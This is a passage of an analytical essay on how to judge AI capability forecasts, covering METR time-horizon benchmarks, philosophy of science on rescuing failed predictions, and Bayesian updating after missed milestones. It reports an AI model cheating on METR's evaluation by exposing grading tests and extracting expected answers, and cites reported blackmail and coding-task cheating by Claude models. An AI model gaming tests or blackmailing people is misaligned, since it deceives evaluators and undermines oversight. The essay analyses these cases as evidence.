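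The larger collection soon had too few hard tasks too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. When a model solves most of METR's tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond nearly all the data, and a few successes or failures on the longest tasks can move the crossing a long way. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the test looks exhausted only because METR's headline figure uses a 50% success threshold, and that a threshold of 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room. He's right about that, but a forecaster who had named the 50% figure couldn't switch afterwards without changing the forecast.

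### One model, three verdicts

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

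METR normally scores such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the results with them excluded or counted as successes. Suppose a forecaster had predicted a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, by the end of June 2026.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Was the 40-hour milestone reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
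| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | Yes |

The model and its runs are the same in every row. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the milestone is about useful work, because a company can't use a program that only pretends to work. But this method may understate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts is a compromise, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes is the hardest to defend, because it rewards the model for finding a leaked answer. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how often models cheat, so two careful testers might get different time horizons for the same model.

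METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a single model. But a forecaster who cited this conclusion as evidence that the trend has held would be arguing in a circle, because METR based it partly on the trend.

Costa suggests that every dated forecast should state the version of the test, the tools and computing budget the model may use, and how the judging works. For the 40-hour forecast, a sentence on cheating would have settled the matter in advance. Without one, it is natural to assume that METR's usual rule applies, since it was already public, and under that rule the forecaster missed.

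### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Even a perfectly run benchmark may not measure the work that forecasters care about. METR's tasks are tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Second Thoughts cites METR's own messiness ratings, which averaged 3.2 out of 16 for the longer tasks. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argued that the gap between benchmarks and real work is enormous. He calculated, from figures OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI completes tasks inside those companies, that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks.

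For comparison, he converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style time horizons. Five points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. The converted horizon was roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real one, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the real one. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by more than 100 times. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

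Part of the gap comes from how each side measures human time. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that METR expected a specialist to be up to ten times faster. A company's researchers are specialists in their own work. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gap is only a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. Naam also grants that *AI 2027* warned that benchmark times and real times might differ a lot.

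A better reply concerns his choice of 80%. OpenAI published success rates for two bands of task length, and one can draw a curve like METR's through them by treating every task in a band as if its length were the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
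| Implied 80% time horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough, especially at 80%, which lies well outside both bands. But they suggest that Naam and the forecasters he criticises could both be describing the same data correctly. AI got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The horizon at 80% success hardly grew, as Naam says, while the horizon at 50% doubled about every five months, faster than the seven months of METR's original trend.

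This reply also has weaknesses. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models, so a team that delegated more monitoring would appear to have better AI. And in its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, whereas METR found Anthropic moving about twice as fast as before.

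Naam's figures are good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can leave to AI unsupervised. They are weaker evidence against the forecast growth rates. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every five months it would delay a milestone by about two years without changing the rate of progress. If the gap kept widening, the forecast rate would be wrong.

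Which success rate to use depends on how much work failures create. A 50% rate may be good enough if failures are easy to spot, because a company can run the agent again, but it may save hardly any time if someone has to check the work carefully to find out whether it succeeded. OpenAI's experience so far supports the stricter standard. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

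## When adding an explanation saves a model legitimately

Once everyone agrees that a forecast missed, the forecaster still has to work out which belief to give up. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, explained in the early 1900s why a failed prediction alone doesn't show which belief is wrong.

### What a miss proves

A physicist who wants to test a hypothesis has to combine it with other beliefs, for instance about her instruments, before she can predict anything. If the prediction fails, Duhem argued, she learns that at least one of those beliefs is wrong, but not which one. Let M be the underlying model, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions and O the predicted observation. The reasoning then runs:

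1. If M, A₁, A₂ … Aₙ are all true, O will happen.
2. O did not happen.
3. Therefore M, A₁, A₂ … Aₙ are not all true.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak. A model and six assumptions can be true or false in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the miss rules out only the one in which all seven are true.

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, points out that some hypotheses are easier to test than others. Astronomers could refute Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses, by plotting enough positions that don't lie on one. To calculate a planet's position from Newton's laws of motion and gravity, however, one also has to assume, among other things, that only gravity acts on the planets and that they pull on each other much less than the Sun pulls on them. A bare claim that time horizons double every seven months is a bit like Kepler's law, since anyone who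 trusts the measurements can check it directly. A forecast of when AI will take over research needs many more assumptions.

The November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues is a good example. Its core claim is roughly that AI's research ability is rising fast enough to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. To get from there to a prediction that people can check, one needs at least these assumptions:

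| Auxiliary assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| METR correctly estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed | METR misjudged a pace that is hard to measure |
| AI caused most of that acceleration (METR guessed about 80%) | Extra staff or computing power caused more of it |
| Employees judge fairly well how much AI speeds up their work | They overestimate it |
| Computing power and research staff keep growing about as fast as expected | A financial crash or a chip shortage |
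| People can tell when a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher | The company keeps it secret, or nobody agrees on the signs |
| Nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose | A pause or a ban |

Lifland and colleagues raise several of these doubts themselves. In one of their extrapolations, changing a single assumption moves the milestone by five months, from December 2027 if employees' reports are accurate to July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up has come since.

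Because the milestone was only likely under the forecast, a miss doesn't prove that anything on the list is false. It does make the list as a whole less credible, and Bayes' theorem shows how to divide that loss of confidence among the items.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge, which is why people call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives his example of someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street but doesn't see any when he looks. He could change his mind about the houses, or decide that he is on a different street, or even that he is hallucinating. Quine thought people could keep any belief if they changed enough of the others, though he didn't think all such changes were reasonable. In practice, he said, people prefer to change as little as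 possible and to start with the beliefs that matter least to them. A forecaster who does this will nearly always blame an auxiliary assumption, because the model is what the forecaster cares about most.

### When Popper and Lakatos allow a rescue

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if someone can specify observations that would prove it wrong. He therefore objected to saving a refuted theory by "introducing ad hoc some auxiliary assumption", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016). If a theory's defenders add an exception every time it fails, eventually no observation could count against it.

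Lakatos, a philosopher who revised Popper's ideas, studied the same problem in mathematics. Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, relates the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid. It works for a cube, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. A mathematician can rescue the formula by restricting it to solids without holes. This seems fair, because anyone can see whether a solid has a hole without counting its edges. But a mathematician who excluded every solid that broke the formula would only be claiming that it holds for the solids for which it holds. A forecast can become empty in the same way. If "slowdown" comes to mean anything that makes AI arrive late, then a late arrival can't refute the forecast "2027, unless there is a slowdown".

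Lakatos thought Popper was too strict. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus argued in 1543, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers didn't detect any shift until 1838, because it was too small for their instruments. If they had treated the missing shift as a refutation, they would have abandoned a correct theory.

Lakatos therefore allowed scientists to protect the "hard core" of a theory by changing the auxiliary assumptions around it, but he judged them by the results of these changes over time. He called a series of theories with the same core a research programme. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something that neither the previous version nor any rival would lead people to expect, and some of these predictions come true. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, an extract from his 1970 paper, he calls this "corroborated excess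 empirical content". One of his examples is Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos put Marxism in this category. Marxists had predicted that workers would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country, and they explained only afterwards why neither happened.

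Lakatos's standard is more realistic than Popper's but less decisive. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so a forecaster who has made three bad excuses can still say that the fourth version will be good. Readers can reasonably lose confidence well before that.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't following the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory but dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They worked out where an eighth would have to be to cause the discrepancy. Observers found Neptune in September 1846, and Gillies puts it 52 arcminutes from the predicted position, which is less than twice the width of a full moon.

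Mercury's orbit also didn't quite fit Newton's theory. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts over time, and it was shifting slightly faster than the theory predicted. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess at about 41 arcseconds per century, give or take 2, or roughly a ninetieth of a degree. Le Verrier had tried the approach that worked before and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Albert Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity, which gives an excess of about 43 arcseconds per century without an extra planet.

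In both rescues, Le Verrier gave other astronomers something definite to look for, so Vulcan was a legitimate rescue too, even though it was wrong. It would have become ad hoc if he had responded to every failed search by claiming the planet was smaller or darker.

Finding Neptune did not show that Newton's theory was true, because the theory still could not fully explain Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's theory later did. Similarly, a forecaster could be right that a ban delayed one milestone and still have a model that is wrong for other reasons.

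Duhem thought that scientists had to rely on "good sense" to decide what to give up. He praised the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had long defended the particle theory of light by adjusting his other assumptions. Biot could have adjusted them again when Léon Foucault's experiment showed that light travels more slowly in water than in air, but he stopped defending the theory. But good sense would probably have favoured Vulcan, because the error in Mercury's orbit was tiny, Newton's theory had passed countless tests, and an unseen planet had just explained a very similar problem. Duhem's own good sense wasn't reliable either. Gillies reports that Duhem rejected relativity in a 1915 wartime booklet as an aberration of the German mind.

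### Three tests of a rescue

Good sense is also a poor standard for forecasters judging their own work, because they have a stake in the answer. It would be better to have tests that other people can apply. Three tests seem to avoid this problem:

1. The forecaster named the cause before the miss, or other people can confirm it without using the miss as evidence.
2. The explanation predicts something else that people can look for.
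3. The forecaster would have let the same cause count against the model if events had gone the other way.

Checking the cause separately prevents the circular reasoning in the Euler example. Lakatos asked for a new prediction, which can show that an explanation is false, as happened with Vulcan. Counting the cause both ways avoids the double standards that Tetlock found among his experts. If a forecaster thinks a ban delays AI by a year, and AI arrives on time despite the ban, then the model's forecast was a year too late. A forecaster who would have called that forecast a success is counting the ban only when it helps the model.

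The explanation "the government slowed it down" can pass or fail these tests, depending on the details. Here is an invented version that passes. In December 2026 a forecaster predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher for October 2027. She adds that if a government stops companies from increasing the computing power they use for training, progress will run at half speed for as long as the limit lasts. On 1 April 2027 a government imposes a one-year limit. The remaining six months of progress will now take twelve, so she immediately moves her date to April 2028. She also predicts that time horizons at the affected companies will double every eight months instead of every four, as before. She says that if the milestone arrives in October 2027 anyway, she will conclude that her model underestimated the speed of progress or that computing power matters less than she thought.

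When October passes without the milestone, she has a good case for keeping her model. People can check whether the companies' computing power stopped growing and whether time horizons slowed as she predicted. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, her explanation is probably wrong. It also accounts for only six months of delay, so if there is still no Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028, she will have to explain the rest of the delay another way.

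In the version that fails, another forecaster makes the same prediction for October 2027 without mentioning governments. In January 2028 he blames the "regulatory climate", by which he means some hearings, a bill that never passed and export rules that were already in force when he made the forecast, so he should have allowed for them. He can't name a company that trained less than it had planned or estimate how long the delay was, so he can't offer a new date and other people have nothing to check. If the milestone had arrived in October, he probably wouldn't have said that it arrived despite the regulatory climate.

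He might still be right, since the hearings could have made companies more cautious in ways that left no record. But because his explanation fails the tests, other people have little reason to trust his model as much as they did before the miss.

Real forecasts tend to fall in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that his timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted together to limit progress. He named the cause beforehand, which helps, but he didn't say how much delay to expect from a given amount of action. The slowdown exception in the forecast by Lifland and colleagues omits this too.

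### The charge that theories of AI doom can't be tested

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI risk, of having a theory that nothing could refute. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and write that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. The theory they criticize is from Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that current training methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

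Barnett and colleagues want the prediction about superintelligence to follow from a theory that has passed tests on existing systems. They don't demand evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. But if the theory only yields predictions about future superintelligent AI, they argue, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly, and that the two have since maintained that their theory was compatible with the evidence all along. If that is accurate, their theory resembles what Lakatos called a degenerating programme.

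There is some tension in the charge. If the theory implies nothing about present systems, friendly chatbots can't be evidence against it. Yet Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory would most naturally lead people to expect AIs to be plotting against them, and that users rarely if ever catch one doing so. In that case the theory did have a testable consequence, and the question is whether its defenders rescued it legitimately.

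Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because companies trained it to sound friendly. Anyone can confirm that companies do this. But Yudkowsky and Soares may not apply the same standard to unfriendly behaviour. In their online appendix, they cite cases such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as just what their theory predicts. They could fairly say that such behaviour is more informative because it appears even though companies try to train it away. But they also call language models noisy evidence because the models learned to imitate people on the internet, and people blackmail and cheat too. Barnett and colleagues argue that everything on the list looks human rather than alien.

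One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues replied that an AI's preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. This seems right, and it makes the case for concern depend less on whether an AI's motives would be alien. It also replaces part of the theory the book defends.

Another commenter argued that the case for AI risk has to rest partly on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. He also said that when researchers do produce such behaviour in current models, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Good reasoning can justify concern before there is direct evidence. For example, an engineer can be confident in her calculation that a bridge will collapse under a load nobody has put on it yet, because people have tested her theory on other bridges. Barnett and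 colleagues find this kind of support missing.

Some defenders also say that falsifiability is relative. If optimists and pessimists both expect AI to behave well until it becomes superintelligent, nothing that happens before then can favour either side, and the optimists' theory is no easier to test than the pessimists'. This is a good reply to anyone who treats untestability as a reason to assume that AI will be safe, but it doesn't help to justify the near certainty in the book's title. The charge of untestability therefore weakens confident predictions of doom more than it weakens the view that the risk is serious.

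Dated forecasts of capability are much less vulnerable, because people can check their consequences along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's predictions for 2025, which were specific enough to be wrong, with what happened. They found that progress on the quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75% as more data came in. A different way of averaging would have given 75% or 84% from the start, but they thought it was a worse indicator and led with the lower figure.

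They also wrote in February 2026 that they expected growth in training compute and in human labour to slow down. Slower growth can therefore legitimately explain a later miss, but only to the extent that growth slows more than they expected, because they had already taken the expected slowdown into account.

The charge is stronger against the same forecasters' claims about how a superhuman AI would behave. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals the companies intend. If one arrives in 2027, the forecasters will have been right about the date but could still be wrong about alignment, and if none arrives, a later one could still be unsafe.

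## How much a miss should lower confidence in a model

A forecaster with a good explanation for a miss may still have to trust the model less than before. How much less depends on what rival models predicted, and on how likely the explanation was before the miss. Bayes' rule combines the two. In its odds form it is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation under one model ÷ its chance under the rival)

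The part in brackets is the Bayes factor. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a model mean a probability of 75%, and odds of 1 to 3 mean 25%.

### One miss, with and without a slowdown

Suppose a fast model gives a 70% chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI development, and a slow model gives a 10% chance. Someone who thinks one of the two is right but has no idea which starts at 50% for each, or odds of 1 to 1.

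Suppose nobody slows development and the milestone doesn't arrive. This outcome had a 30% chance under the fast model and a 90% chance under the slow one. Multiplying the even starting odds by 30/90 gives odds of 1 to 3 on the fast model, so confidence in it falls from 50% to 25%. That is a serious loss but far from a refutation. The same miss would have lowered confidence to 5% only if the milestone had about a 95% chance of arriving under the fast model.

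Now suppose that a government publicly bans large training runs early in 2027, and that the ban makes a miss certain under either model. If the ban was also equally likely under both, the Bayes factor is 1 and confidence in the fast model stays at 50%. The forecaster can fairly say that the miss doesn't count against the fast model, but it doesn't support the model either.

A weaker restriction gives a result in between. If it cuts the chance of arrival to 40% under the fast model and 5% under the slow one, a miss lowers confidence in the fast model to about 39%.

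Often nobody will be sure whether there was a slowdown, because companies can hold back without announcing it. Suppose there was a 50% chance of a slowdown that would block the milestone, whichever model is right. Without a slowdown, the chance of a miss is 30% under the fast model and 90% under the slow one. The overall chance of a miss is then 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 30%, or 65%, under the fast model, and 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90%, or 95%, under the slow model. If the two models began equally likely, a miss lowers confidence in the fast model from 50% to 65 / (65 + 95), or about 41%.

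A slowdown that nobody can confirm may still preserve most of the confidence in a model, but only if the slowdown was fairly likely beforehand. If people had given it a 2% chance, the miss would lower confidence in the fast model to about 26%, almost the same as if there had been no slowdown. If they had given it a 50% chance, finding out whether it happened would be worth some effort, because confidence in the fast model would rise from 41% to 50% if it had and fall to 25% if it hadn't.

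### When fast progress provokes the slowdown

So far we have assumed that the slowdown is equally likely under both models. It may not be, because alarming progress is one of the main reasons people would want to restrict AI. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described a sharp rise in alarm among people who worry about AI takeover. The following month, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, Dario Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development, saying what legislation should contain and listing steps Anthropic had already taken on its own.

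Suppose, then, that the chance of a slowdown is 60% if the fast model is right and 20% if the slow one is. As before, a slowdown always blocks the milestone. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance under the fast model | Chance under the slow model | Confidence in the fast model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, and so a miss | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| No slowdown, milestone missed | 12% | 72% | 14% |
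| No slowdown, milestone reached | 28% | 8% | 78% |

Observing the slowdown raises confidence in the fast model from 50% to 75%, even though the milestone is never reached. All of the evidence comes from the slowdown, because the miss was certain once the slowdown happened. Similarly, if a town evacuates people who live below a dam, that is some evidence that the dam was in danger, even if the dam holds after engineers lower the water.

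The argument is also convenient for forecasters, because with these numbers a ban raises confidence in the fast model nearly as much as the milestone's arrival would. Anyone who makes the argument should therefore have good reasons for the 60% and the 20%, preferably written down before the ban. Fast progress may not make a slowdown more likely by a given date. Legislatures take a long time to act, so they may impose a slowdown in time only if AI develops slowly, and a government that thinks a rival country is close to a breakthrough might speed up. If the percentages were reversed, the same ban would lower confidence in the fast model to 25%.

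A forecaster who accepts the argument also has to accept the middle row of the table, because if slowdowns are a sign of fast progress, the lack of one is evidence of slow progress. Learning that there was no slowdown lowers confidence in the fast model from 50% to 33%, and the miss then lowers it to 14%, well below the 25% in the original example. Someone who would count a ban as support for the model, but wouldn't count the lack of one against it, is applying the double standard that Tetlock found among his experts. Before the event, the expected gains and losses in confidence have to balance. In the table, the three outcomes have overall chances of 40%, 42% and 18%, and the average of the final column, weighted by those chances, is exactly the 50% the forecaster started with.

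Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. If a government acts because of METR's report, people who have already taken that report into account should give the government's decision no further weight. The decision is informative only if whoever made it knew something that others didn't. If a company stopped work on an unreleased model because of what the model could do, outsiders would learn something new, though the company might also have had commercial or legal reasons for stopping. If politicians passed a ban because a frightening forecast had become famous, the ban would be little evidence that the forecast was right, since a wrong forecast could have become just as famous.

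### Dividing the blame between model and assumption

Forecasters can use the same arithmetic to work out how much to doubt an auxiliary assumption, here that nobody slowed development. If a hidden slowdown has a 50% chance under both models, a miss lowers confidence in that assumption from 50% to 37.5% and confidence in the fast model from 50% to 41%. This is a Bayesian answer to the Duhem–Quine problem of which belief to blame for a failed prediction.

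The philosopher Jon Dorling worked out the best-known answer of this kind in 1979, using an example from astronomy. The Moon appeared to be speeding up very gradually, and Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this. Later John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers hardly doubted Newton's theory, but instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar effects on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

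Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows that this apparently one-sided reaction could have been rational. He supposes that an astronomer was 90% confident in Newton's theory and 60% confident in the assumption. If the assumption was false, the unexplained speeding-up was about as likely under Newton's theory as under any other. If the assumption was true, Newton's theory ruled the result out, as did nearly all its rivals. Dorling estimates that theories predicting the result held only about 2% of the rivals' total probability. Apart from a factor that cancels, the probability of the result was therefore 0.4 under Newton's theory and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 0.412, under its rivals. Because these are almost equal, confidence in Newton's theory fell only from 90% to 89.7%, while confidence in the assumption fell from 60% to 0.3%.

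Newton's theory survived because its rivals couldn't explain the result any better. Dorling found that the theory's higher starting probability mattered much less than he had first supposed. Even if the astronomer starts at 60% for the theory and 90% for the assumption, the theory falls only to 56%, while the assumption falls to about 7%.

Dorling contrasts this with Marx's failed prediction that workers would become poorer. Nearly every rival theory led people to expect rising living standards, so the failure badly damaged Marx's theory. One excuse Dorling imagines for Marx is that capitalists read his book and changed their behavior, which closely resembles an AI forecaster's claim that a warning worked. But Marx could predict a revolution only if he was almost certain that capitalists would not change, so he had already given this excuse very little probability.

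AI forecasts resemble Marx's case more than Newton's, because many models with slower progress predict a miss without assuming a slowdown. A forecaster who said the milestone was very likely to arrive in 2027, with no exception for a slowdown, must also have thought a slowdown unlikely. Blaming the miss on a slowdown that nobody can confirm therefore does little to defend the forecaster's model.

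Michael Strevens proposed a different Bayesian treatment in 2001. He isolates what people learn from the bare fact that the theory and the assumption can't both be true, and sets aside anything else the result may reveal. If T and A are the starting probabilities of the theory and the assumption, and the two are independent, the theory's new probability is

T × (1 − A) / (1 − T × A)

With Dorling's starting figures of 90% for the theory and 60% for the assumption, this gives 78% for the theory and, by the matching formula, 13% for the assumption. Swapping the starting figures swaps the results. On this approach, the less probable of the two beliefs always remains the less probable, however well rival theories explain the result. The formula gives the same answer as Dorling's when the rivals would have made the result certain.

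The paper *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two treatments and favors Dorling's. That seems right for AI forecasts, since people usually know what the rival models predicted and Strevens's treatment would ignore that information. Strevens's formula also applies only when the theory and the assumption together rule out the result. The fast model in the example left a 30% chance of a miss even without a slowdown, so the model and the assumption could both be true despite a miss.

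### The objection that the numbers come from nowhere

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls this sort of calculation "Dorling's homework problem". In her view, the exercise is to find probabilities that produce the verdict scientists are already known to have reached. Swapping the roles of theory and assumption throughout the calculation would put the blame on Newton's theory instead, and Bayes' rule can't determine which set of probabilities is right. Hartmann (2024) defends Bayesianism as a way of studying scientific method but doesn't think Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

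The problem Mayo complains about also arises in the AI example. Suppose a believer is 90% confident in the fast model and a sceptic is 10% confident, and both put the chance of a hidden slowdown at 50%, whichever model is right. The milestone then fails to arrive.

| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the fast model before the miss | 90% | 10% |
| Confidence in the fast model after the miss | 86% | 7% |
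| Chance of a hidden slowdown after the miss | 74% | 54% |

They saw the same evidence and did the arithmetic correctly, but they now disagree about whether a slowdown occurred, which they didn't before. The believer thinks one probably did, mostly because the miss would otherwise count against the fast model. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists commonly see such resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in human reasoning, and he examines it using the Bayesian approach. The believer is right to lose only a little confidence if the 90% was justified, but if it wasn't, Bayes' rule won't correct the 90% quickly.

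Mayo would say that neither of them has shown that a slowdown happened. She distinguishes between having grounds to blame an assumption and lacking grounds to clear it. In the Moon example, she thinks the astronomers' evidence at the time only left them unable to clear the assumption, so Dorling's 0.3% for it was far too confident. To blame tidal friction, they needed a test that the friction explanation would probably have failed if it were wrong. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly argues that scientists can measure how well each auxiliary hypothesis has stood up to testing without relying on Bayes.

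Anyone who suspects a hidden slowdown should follow this advice and look for cancelled training runs or idle chips, rather than infer the slowdown from the miss. But the Bayesian calculation is still useful. Mayo's objection is strongest when historians choose the probabilities after they know the outcome. Forecasters can write theirs down beforehand, and other people can try different numbers to see which ones matter. In the example, changing the starting confidence in the fast model affects the result far more than the miss does, so the believer and the sceptic would learn more by arguing about why they started at 90% and 10%.

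### Dates that keep receding

Under some models, ruling out each year that passes without the predicted event is enough to move the median date back a full year. People often mock forecasters whose dates move back at this rate, but the forecasters only sometimes deserve it.

Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. This might suit a breakthrough that researchers could make at any time. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.8ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 3.1 years, so at the end of 2026 the median arrival date is early 2030. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the chance for each remaining year is still 20%, so the median is still 3.1 years away and moves to early 2031. After ten years without the milestone, the forecaster's median would have moved to early 2040 without any change to the model.

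The ten empty years are still evidence against the model. They had about an 11% chance under the model, but would have had a 60% chance under a rival with a 5% yearly chance. One empty year favours the rival by a factor of only 1.19, but ten favour it by about 5.6. If a forecaster began with equal confidence in the two, the median forecast would move from 6 years ahead at the start to nearly 11 years ahead after the ten empty years. The forecast date should then move later by more than a year for each year that passes, because the forecaster is ruling out early dates and also losing confidence in the faster model.

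When a forecast's median date passes without the event, some of the shift to a later date is automatic. Half of the forecaster's probability lay after the old median, so if the forecaster has learned nothing else, the new median should be the date by which the old forecast gave a 75% chance. A forecaster who moves the date further than that has also become more pessimistic about the pace of progress, and one who moves it less has found some reason for optimism.

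Forecasters can also change their median date well before it arrives. Astral Codex Ten reported that between the summer of 2024 and April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. He presumably thought it very unlikely to happen in those months, so most of the change must have come from revising his view rather than from ruling those months out.

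A model that predicts a narrow window leaves much less room to move the forecast date back after a miss. Suppose it gives the milestone a 45% chance of arriving in 2027, 45% in 2028 and 10% at any later time. A miss in 2027 is no great surprise, and the chance for 2028 rises to 82%. But if the milestone doesn't arrive in 2028 either, only the later dates remain, and the model originally gave those 10%. The model with a constant 20% chance each year gave two misses in a row a probability of 64%, so the two misses favour it over the narrow model by more than six to one. A forecaster who then moves the window to 2029 and 2030 has adopted a new model and ought to say so.

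Many AI forecasts are closer to the narrow window, because they extend a trend until it reaches a threshold. If Kokotajlo's August guesses about coding uplift were right, an Automated Coder was 21 months away, and a year later it should be nine months away. If it is still 21 months away then, at least one of the guesses was wrong. A model with a constant yearly chance would also keep the date 21 months ahead, but his model doesn't have one, so he couldn't use that as a defense.

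### Several misses from one model

The Bayes factors from several misses can be multiplied only if the milestones are independent under each model. Suppose the fast model gave three milestones a 70% chance each of arriving by the end of 2027, the slow model gave each of them 10%, and none arrived. One miss alone would take the fast model from 50% to 25%, a Bayes factor of 3 against it. If the three were independent, the combined factor would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which would take the fast model from 50% to under 4%.

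But suppose all three milestones depend on the same breakthrough, so that they arrive together or not at all. The first miss then guarantees the other two, so they add no evidence. The Bayes factor for the whole set is 3, and the fast model stays at 25%. Real milestones usually fall somewhere between these cases, so combining them requires estimating how likely the second miss was given the first, and how likely the third was given both.

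In August 2026 the AI Futures Project had three ways to estimate how much effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. They were based on time horizons, coding uplift and the revenue of AI companies. As Lifland and colleagues explain, each method sets this same number in one model. The three are therefore not separate forecasts, and if the model is wrong about how fast effective compute will grow, all of them could give dates that are too early.

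The part of the model that calculates uplift, as Lifland and colleagues describe it, includes a setting for whether AI automates coding tasks gradually or nearly all at once. If that setting is wrong, both the uplift forecast and the predicted date of the Automated Coder could be wrong, and it would be unfair to count those as two independent failures.

Successes are also weaker evidence when the forecasts aren't independent. Agreement on a date among the three methods is less reassuring than agreement among three unrelated models. If ten forecasters who all rely on METR's measurements turn out to be right, it may be because they shared one good source.

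### Evidence before the deadline

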